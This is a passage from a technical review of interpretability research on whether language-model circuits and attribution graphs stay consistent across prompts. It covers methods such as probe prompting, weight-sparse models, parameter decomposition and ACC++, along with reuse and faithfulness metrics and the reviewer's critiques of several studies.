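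For the rest, the same researchers built CircuitLens, which comes closer to actually merging per-prompt graphs. It samples 100 texts that activate a feature and traces which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation in each text. It then uses the Jaccard index to compare these sets of contributors for every pair of texts, and groups texts with similar sets.

In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in the first layer had 1.05 such groups on average, so one list of incoming edges described it well. The average was 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. A single list of edges into a layer 7 feature would mix several ways of activating it. The exact counts depend on the clustering settings, and the researchers suspect the method picks up sub-circuits as well as main circuits.

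Several groups can share the same function. For example, one feature in layer 12 fired on a confusing variety of words. When the researchers kept only the earlier tokens that had contributed through attention, they found that each word referred to something already mentioned, or came with a marker such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature therefore had much the same role even though the routes into it differed.

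### Grouping features with probe prompts

A less ambitious approach merges the nodes of a graph and leaves the edges alone. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) starts from the attribution graph of one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related prompts about the same concepts, and the method records where each feature fires on them. Fixed rules then group features that have the same role and name.

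Adding prompts can change the interpretation of a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaked on the word "is". On the others, it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital". The feature promotes "capital" as the next word, which the Dallas graph alone could not have shown.

Reading such a graph by hand takes about two hours. For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. These groups accounted for more of the graph than a published human annotation that used 21 features in five groups.

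To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one entity for another in Gemma-2-2B, for example by suppressing the groups for Indiana and amplifying those for Minnesota. They ran 44,596 interventions, though the conference listing, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596. One control used random features from the same layers, and another used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence.

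| Question | Swaps that worked with labelled groups | With random features | With influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls rule out the possibility that any strong intervention would have the same effect. Attention could also change in response to the swaps, unlike in the tests of attribution graphs by Ameisen and colleagues. But the researchers counted a swap as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a strength separately for each pair, so using one fixed combination and strength would work less well. All four domains involve the same two-step recall of facts. The swaps also test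 whether the groups are labeled correctly, and provide little evidence about whether the edges between them are the same on every prompt.

### Models with few connections

Interference would be much less of a problem if most connections did not exist. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

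One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to attend to the quotation mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The same nine edges handle both kinds of quotation mark because the graph includes the neuron that distinguishes them.

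The four central parts of this circuit (the two neurons and two channels of the head) have only 41 edges in the whole model. Nine belong to the circuit, so the other 32 must serve other contexts or do little. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without examples of the task. The result would be a fully global graph, built without co-activation statistics.

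Another of their circuits let them predict how the model would behave on new inputs. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a longer list should dilute the signal and cause errors. Longer lists did cause errors, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But it also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

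However, Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have tried training a sparse model to imitate each layer of an existing ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

### Splitting the parameters themselves

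Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, address the merging problem most directly. They leave the model as it is and write each of its weight matrices as a sum of very simple ones,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top ,$$

where every $U_c$ and $V_c$ is a single vector. A correction term makes up any difference, so that the total is exactly the original matrix. The sum may have more terms, or subcomponents, than the matrix has rows or columns. The aim is to find subcomponents of which only a few matter on any given input.

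The method decides which subcomponents matter using an idea from its predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). A learned function takes the input and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

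The predecessor picked these strengths at random, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination that does the most damage. This guards against a failure that ordinary circuit tests miss. Suppose one prompt needs subcomponents 1 and 2, and another needs 2 and 3. An ordinary faithfulness test would confirm that 1 and 2 suffice for the first prompt, but not whether adding 3, as a merged circuit does, would harm the output. In the two-path network, the linear graphs for the two contexts pass the ordinary test separately, but together they output 10 in both contexts. If the first prompt's output is preserved under every setting of subcomponent 3, the merged circuit will work for that prompt.

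The guarantee depends on how well training approximates a search over all combinations. Even with the guarantee, the merged circuit can still grow large if every new prompt needs a few new subcomponents.

The importance function also gives a rule for which parts apply to which input, which a collection of per-prompt graphs lacks. But the function is itself trained, so its predictions of which parts matter don't show why those parts matter.

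Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many subcomponents were interpretable, including some that span several attention heads. They also used what they had learned to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. Nobody has shown that this works in a model of the size people use.

### How far away is a complete account?

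Work on very small models suggests that fully understanding a larger one is still far off. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Their standard is stricter than a readable graph, but a 67-million-parameter model is more than 100,000 times larger than the one they failed to understand.

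The two best-known industrial teams have turned to other goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* at Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues had developed attribution graphs. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and investigators need to find out why models misbehave. A team could reasonably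 make this change even if global graphs were achievable in ten years, so it is weaker evidence against them than it may seem.

Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in a well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata believes that most neurons in language models are understandable too. If so, a global graph could use the model's own neurons as nodes and weights as edges, with no transcoder or error terms. It would still have to account for attention, and for neurons that are clear individually but take part in different computations on different prompts.

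## Do prompts of the same task use the same circuit?

Two prompts of the same task can use nearly the same attention heads and MLP blocks but mostly different neurons. Whether they use the same circuit therefore depends on the size of the parts one counts, the method for scoring them, and the cut-off for including them. These choices can affect the measured overlap more than whether the two prompts come from the same task.

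### Counting how often a part comes back

Li and Subramani made the same comparison for components and for single neurons inside MLP blocks. They preferred neurons to learned features partly because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They ran 1,000 prompts per task through five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each prompt $i$, they scored every part with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as the circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains the parts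 that appear in at least half of the per-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

Reuse is a poor guide to how much two prompts' circuits overlap because of its one-half threshold. Suppose each neuron in some pool appears in 40% of the circuits. Two circuits then share 40% of their neurons on average, but no neuron reaches the threshold, so reuse is zero. Reuse can also overstate overlap. If half the prompts used one set of parts and the other half used a completely different set, every part would just reach the threshold and reuse would be 100%.

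When Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared in all 1,000 circuits, these made up 38.5% of a per-prompt circuit on average. This rules out two disjoint mechanisms at the level of components, because no component would then appear in every circuit. For neurons, reuse was already close to zero when they counted those that appeared in at least 85% of circuits.

### Nearly every MLP block, every time

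The 88.6% is less impressive given what the component circuits contain. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is 24 components. For addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so these circuits were almost bound to overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuits included all 28 MLP blocks and 42 of the 672 heads.

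A circuit that contains nearly every MLP block is also unlikely to be specific to one task. To test this, Li and Subramani ablated each task circuit by setting its activity to zero. They compared the damage with that from a control, a random set of parts from outside the circuit with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{control ablated})-\mathrm{acc}(S\text{ ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{nothing ablated})},$$

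where acc is accuracy on 200 new prompts. They also measured a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated everything with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP).

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
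| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For component circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating an unrelated task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as ablating the task's own. For neuron circuits, ablating the task's own did far more damage. Replacing activity with its average instead of zero gave similar results.

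The necessity figure of 0.56 for components under EAP-IG may partly reflect that MLP blocks matter more than attention heads. If the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all the MLP blocks, none are left for the control, so the control can't have the same mix of MLP blocks and attention heads.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components within this overlap. Using the strictest threshold, they separated the components common to both circuits in each pair of tasks from those in only one. Ablating the common components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so at least one task has components of its own.

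In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, 14 of them MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when no other token is useful. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Components like these could belong to every circuit because every task requires them. If so, circuits could overlap heavily and still perform quite different computations.

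High reuse also doesn't seem to indicate a better-trained model. In OLMo-2-1B, which has published checkpoints from throughout training, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This fits the toy networks of Saxe and colleagues, in which shared paths learned first. But a model that has barely started to learn may also reuse the same components because it isn't yet doing anything specific to the task.

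### Two methods can disagree more than two tasks

EAP-IG and RelP found component circuits for the same task in the same model that had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A researcher who scored one set of prompts with EAP-IG and another with RelP could therefore find very different circuits even if the model was doing the same thing on both.

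EAP-IG and RelP may disagree partly because they treat gates differently. Both multiply a difference in activity by a slope. EAP-IG computes the slope of the real model, in which a change in one component can shift the attention patterns of later ones. RelP computes it with the attention patterns, the normalisation and the gating part of each activation function held fixed. A component that matters mainly because it changes where a later head attends would therefore tend to score lower under RelP. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation, and the methods also compute their slopes at different inputs. RelP uses the corrupted prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages over blends of the corrupted and clean prompts.

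The disagreement is a problem for any claim about one particular circuit, but less so for the contrast between components and neurons, which both methods found.

### Do different neurons mean a different procedure?

A single fixed procedure can produce low reuse across prompts, so a figure of 3.9% does not show that the model solves nearly every prompt in its own way. In the arithmetic graph of Ameisen and colleagues, one lookup feature detects a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. The model needs that feature to compute 36+59 but not 32+51, although it uses the same lookup table for both. The more finely one divides a model, the more of its parts will stand for particular contents, such as a digit or a name.

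Li and Subramani's experiment with features gives some support to this reading. They repeated their tests on Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoder features as the parts. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons and above 90% for components. For addition, it was 41% for features and 4% for neurons, so features seem to capture something common to addition prompts that neurons don't. On the other tasks, the figures for features and neurons were similar. Using a dictionary with four times as many features did not change the result much.

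On the IOI task, at least half of the prompts shared a set of 256 features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the correct name became at least 160,000 times less probable. Some of that difference comes from removing more features, since each prompt's own set had roughly 1,000 to 3,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

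We would expect such a difference if "Mary" and "Bilbo" have their own features, even if the model finds the indirect object the same way in both cases. Counting shared parts cannot distinguish a change of content from a change of procedure, because both bring in new neurons. To distinguish them, we would need to know what the parts send to each other and whether the differences depend on the structure of the sentence or the names in it.

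### Tracing why a head attended

The tracing method of Franco and colleagues, ACC++, supplies this kind of information for attention. It starts from one head that attends from a destination token $d$ to a source token $s$. The score before softmax is $x_d^\top W_{QK}\,x_s$, where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the two tokens. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple terms, $W_{QK}=\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. The score then becomes

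$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_d)\,(v_k\cdot x_s).$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the destination with a direction $v_k$ at the source. It contributes a lot only if the destination vector has a large component along $u_k$ and the source vector has a large component along $v_k$. Each pair works like a channel through which earlier parts of the model can affect where the head attends.

The residual stream is a sum, so $x_d$ is the total of what earlier components wrote at that token. ACC++ splits it into those outputs $o_i$, then splits each output along the directions $u_k$. Each resulting piece, $u_k(u_k\cdot o_i)$, is a candidate signal. Franco and colleagues rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and remove them one at a time, starting with the largest effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused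 the head to attend there. The source side uses the same procedure with the directions $v_k$.

The method uses the attention weight, after softmax, because a signal can raise a token's score without increasing its weight. For example, a signal that adds 3 to every token's score leaves the weights unchanged. An earlier version used only the scores and included many components that turned out not to matter.

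To build a whole circuit, the researchers start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. They trace the signals behind each component's attention, then repeat the process for the components that sent those signals. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gives an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges per prompt, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier version. Most signals use a single direction. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted version of the prompt, so tracing hundreds of prompts separately is practical.

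ACC++ doesn't trace through MLP blocks, which dominate Li and Subramani's component circuits. If an MLP block sends a signal to a head, ACC++ identifies the block but not the components that caused it to send the signal.

### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with two orders of the names and 15 wordings, such as sentences that begin with "While" or "Then". They represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their signals, computed the Jaccard index for every pair of prompts, and grouped the circuits with a standard clustering algorithm.

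In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of the names. Within each cluster, the prompts' wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits split into more, smaller clusters, mostly by wording.

This split by name order is much better evidence of a systematic difference than a low average overlap. The algorithm had no information about the order of the names, and random tracing errors would not have grouped the prompts by it. Particular names don't explain the split either, since they changed from prompt to prompt. A researcher who tested GPT-2 small with only one name order would have seen one consistent circuit and missed the other.

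The split also shows that averaging over prompts can mislead. Both clusters include head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), a name mover that receives partly opposite signals under the two name orders. Averaging over both orders would partly cancel these signals and make the head's input look weak, although it is strong on every prompt.

In mGPT, the circuits for the multilingual prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. An English and a French sentence with the same name order had more similar circuits than two English sentences with different orders. Within each order, circuits differed more between less closely related languages. These differences correlated with standard measures of distance between languages, at 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, but four languages give only six pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

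Whether these clusters are two circuits or one depends partly on how a circuit is defined. GPT-2 small has largely one IOI circuit if circuits are defined by their components, but at least two if they are defined by their signals. The gated description from earlier would contain both sets of signals, along with the parts that detect the order of the names. A circuit from one cluster might still work on prompts from another, as Bayat Makou found for sequences with rare and common tokens.

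### One addition circuit or sixty-four?

Most of these comparisons first sort parts into those inside the circuit and those outside. A part ranked just above the cut-off on one prompt and just below it on another then counts as a difference. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off with "soft circuits", which give every edge $e$ a number:

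$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge $e$ ablated, and $L$ measures performance on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$. The number is the average change in performance from ablating $e$. To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks their edges and computes the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from 1 to 8, and found a soft circuit for each group in Gemma-2-2B. If groups are linked when their circuits have a correlation of at least 0.4, all 64 belong to one family. At a threshold of 0.6, there are about five families, including those for operands of equal length, a longer first operand and a longer second operand. As the threshold approaches 1, every group becomes its own family. The same measurements can therefore be correctly described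 as one, five or 64 circuits, depending on the threshold.

Sun argues that the families matter because they correlate with differences in accuracy. Swapping the operands of a sum does not change the answer, so a model that had really learned addition should handle an eight-digit number plus a two-digit one as well as the reverse. Gemma-2-2B had different circuits depending on which operand was longer, and its accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20%. This is a correlation in one model. Groups with different numbers of digits also have prompts of different lengths, which might change both the circuits and the accuracy. Most of the model's 79,000 edges presumably have almost no effect on any sum, so their ranking may be mostly noise, and so may some of the correlation.

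A second experiment tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on Boolean expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions with only "not", parentheses do not change the value, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when they were present. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value. The circuits differed there too, but adding parentheses no longer hurt accuracy much. A model needs to treat two prompts differently when their structure affects the answer, so the same degree of circuit variation can be a defect in one task and necessary in another.

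Sun also reports that asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on a task about sports facts. But Sun compared circuits from random fifths of the dataset, which did not differ systematically. As Sun acknowledges, this comes close to measuring how noisy the circuits are. Step-by-step reasoning may have reduced that noise without making the models' procedures more uniform.

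### How much of the model does one prompt need?

Small circuits exist for single prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for the connections that explain a model's answer to one question. On MMLU, a circuit with 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question, on average. According to Franco and colleagues, Wu and Barez found these circuits by combining EAP-IG scores over several paraphrases of the question. So even a circuit for a "single" prompt may depend on pooling scores across paraphrases, and it may leave out parts that only the original wording uses.

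In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied how the size of the necessary circuit varies across ordinary text, using about 5,000 Wikipedia passages and ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each edge in their graph carries a vector into one token position at one layer, and its score is the size of that vector as a share of everything that arrives there. Starting from the last token in the last layer, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into the graph built so far. They then ran the model with only those edges and compared its predictions with the full model's.

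About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most probable next token. With 1% of the edges, the circuit recovered 40–60% of the full model's probability distribution over next tokens. Each further small gain took many more edges. Circuits therefore look smaller when they are tested only on whether they recover the top answer, as is usual for tasks like IOI.

Prompts tended to need larger circuits when the model was uncertain about its prediction, though the correlation was weak (0.22 on average across models). They tended to need smaller ones when the next token was a frequent one. The same passages tended to need large circuits in different models, with an average correlation of 0.52, so the amount of computation depends to a fair extent on the text. This variation complicates any comparison that uses a fixed circuit size. If one prompt needs twice as many edges as another, taking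 the top 10% for both will cut useful edges from one circuit or add useless edges to the other.

Kervadec and colleagues compared the components of the circuits for two randomly chosen passages and found a Jaccard index of about 0.5 at the 0.1% level. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each circuit's components are also in the other. The overlap was about 20 standard deviations above what their null model predicted.

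These passages had no task in common beyond predicting the next word. Together with the 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between different tasks, the result suggests that a Jaccard index of around 0.5 between component circuits is ordinary, so it is not evidence that two prompts share a task-specific mechanism. However, 0.5 is not an exact baseline, because the methods differ and edge size does not directly measure causal importance.

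### Does a neuron keep its job?

Low reuse at the neuron level is less of a problem if each neuron has the same role in every context, because the model would then be using different neurons from a fixed set of parts for each prompt. But if a neuron's role changes with the context, finding it in two circuits would be little evidence that the circuits work the same way.

Part of what an MLP neuron does is the same on every prompt, because it always adds its activity times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Context can change the size and sign of the neuron's activity, but not the vector it multiplies. Prompts of the same task could still differ in what activates the neuron, what effect its vector has on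 later layers, and which later parts respond to it.

In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

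In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it asks about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper. The inputs that activate the neuron seem unrelated, but its output has the same effect in both cases. Circuits for the two prompts would share this neuron but differ in most of the components that feed into it, much as the two IOI clusters share head 9.9.

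Cammarata reaches a similar view from an audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activity, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2–4%. Apparent second jobs often turned out to be extensions of the first. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job. The definition of a job matters a good deal because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of contexts.

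A more direct test is to trace a neuron's connections in many contexts and see whether they fall into groups. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then clustered the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. Some had several, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

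They also wrote short descriptions of the neurons and tested whether another model could use them to predict the neurons' activity. It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, which is a fairly easy test. When it simulated a neuron's strong activity token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating that neuron. The descriptions worked best for strong activity. Weak activity mattered less, since ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%.

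These results help reconcile the low neuron reuse that Li and Subramani measured with the idea that neurons have stable functions. A neuron that always promotes "John" belongs in the circuit only when "John" is a candidate, so it would rarely appear in as many as half of the circuits for a task. But this doesn't show that the model combines those neurons in the same way on every prompt.

A circuit for one prompt in a large model could also contain too many neurons for anyone to read, even if every neuron has a clear and constant role. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold.

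## Does a faithful circuit show that there is only one mechanism?

No, a high faithfulness score shows only that a circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the test prompts. Some prompts may not use all of those edges, or may use them differently. If a researcher pools prompts that the model handles by two different mechanisms, the resulting circuit can contain both and score well on all the prompts.

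### What an average hides

The usual procedure keeps the edges with the highest average scores. This assumes that all the prompts share one mechanism but doesn't test whether they do. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A, which scores 1 on them and 0 on the rest, and the other half depend in the same way on edge B. Edge C scores 0.2 on every prompt. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so a two-edge circuit would contain A and B. It would work on every prompt even though no prompt needs both edges, just as a pooled circuit fits both contexts of the two-path network.

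If only a tenth of the prompts depend on B, its average score drops to 0.1 and C replaces it in the circuit. The circuit then fails on those prompts, but its average faithfulness can still be about 0.9. Averaging can also miss an edge that matters on every prompt, because scores of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half average to 0.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes the assumption in statistical terms, with circuit discovery assuming that each component has one importance score for the whole population of prompts. Researchers seldom report how uncertain their estimate of that score is, but error bars alone wouldn't reveal a mixture. With enough prompts, the estimate of 0.5 for edge A would become very precise but still be wrong for every individual prompt.

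### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks to see what the procedure would return. One task was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, where the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. They used 600 prompts for each circuit, scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%, which is around 50,000 edges in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

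| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So the mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two, with little sign of a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

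These percentages also suggest why mixing the circuits barely lowers the score. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit (28% plus 15%), yet it matches that circuit's score. More than half of the arithmetic circuit was apparently dispensable, so a budget of 5% leaves plenty of room for a second mechanism.

Mixing had a similar effect in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with EAP-IG. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, they also varied the proportions of IOI and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated circuit, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

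Mixing two tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both. With EAP, a cruder method, the circuit for mixed arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so in effect it covered only arithmetic. Testing each task separately would reveal that failure. Successful mixtures are harder to detect because they pass every ordinary test.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

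A dataset for one task could contain several mechanisms without anyone knowing. To look for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks by changing the number of items, the wording or order, or the kind of name, for example replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". They then paired variants that differed in only one of these respects and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts.

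Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit found on variant $i$ when tested on variant $j$. The circuit fails to transfer if it falls short of the circuit found on $j$ itself by more than the noise floor:

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j).$$

To estimate the floor $\epsilon_j$, they drew two bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) from the variant's 200 test prompts and compared how the variant's own circuit scored on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056, and the largest was 0.219.

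The 136 pairs come from GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each tested only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

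The totals mostly describe entity binding in two models. The pairs also aren't independent, because in each model 28 pairs come from the same eight variants, whose questions ask about different items.

A more serious problem is that the noise floor covers only the choice of test prompts, while a circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* confirms that EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits for new prompts drawn from the same distribution, and proposes a scoring method that reduces the problem. In Rai and colleagues' own data, circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all. So for most pairs, changing the variant altered the circuit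 hardly more than changing the sample did. (Half-sized samples are noisier, so 0.58 is probably a little low as a baseline.) Some of the one-way results could come from an unlucky set of discovery prompts, and the published figures don't show how many.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers as their best evidence for distinct mechanisms, but not all seven are convincing. A score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model perfectly. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the last of eight items counts as a failure on questions about the third because it scores 0.96, while the third item's own circuit scores 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1. On questions about the fourth item, the same circuit scores 0.92 and the fourth item's own circuit scores 0.98, a gap that barely exceeds the floor.

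The change from names to letters provides stronger evidence. It broke transfer in both directions in all three models, with shortfalls of 0.27 and 0.13 in GPT-2 small. In Llama, the circuits for the first and last of eight items also failed clearly on each other's prompts, by 0.39 and 0.18. These pairs are reasonable evidence that a single task can involve more than one mechanism, but they are a small share of the 136 pairs.

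### What can one-way transfer mean?

The largest group, 86 pairs, is the hardest to interpret. In Qwen, the circuit for the last item scores 0.93 on questions about that item, and the circuit for the first item scores only 0.27 on them. In the other direction, the last item's circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first item, so it passes. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results put that score at 0.80.)

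Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may be distinct but partly overlap. At least two less interesting explanations are also possible.

When transfer between two circuits works in only one direction, one of the circuits may be poor. In Qwen, the circuit found on entity-binding prompts with full stops between the items scores 0.45 on its own prompts and 0.53 on prompts with commas. The circuit found on prompts with commas scores 1.07 and 1.10 on the same two sets. This counts as one-way transfer, but the obvious explanation is that the discovery run on the full-stop prompts went badly.

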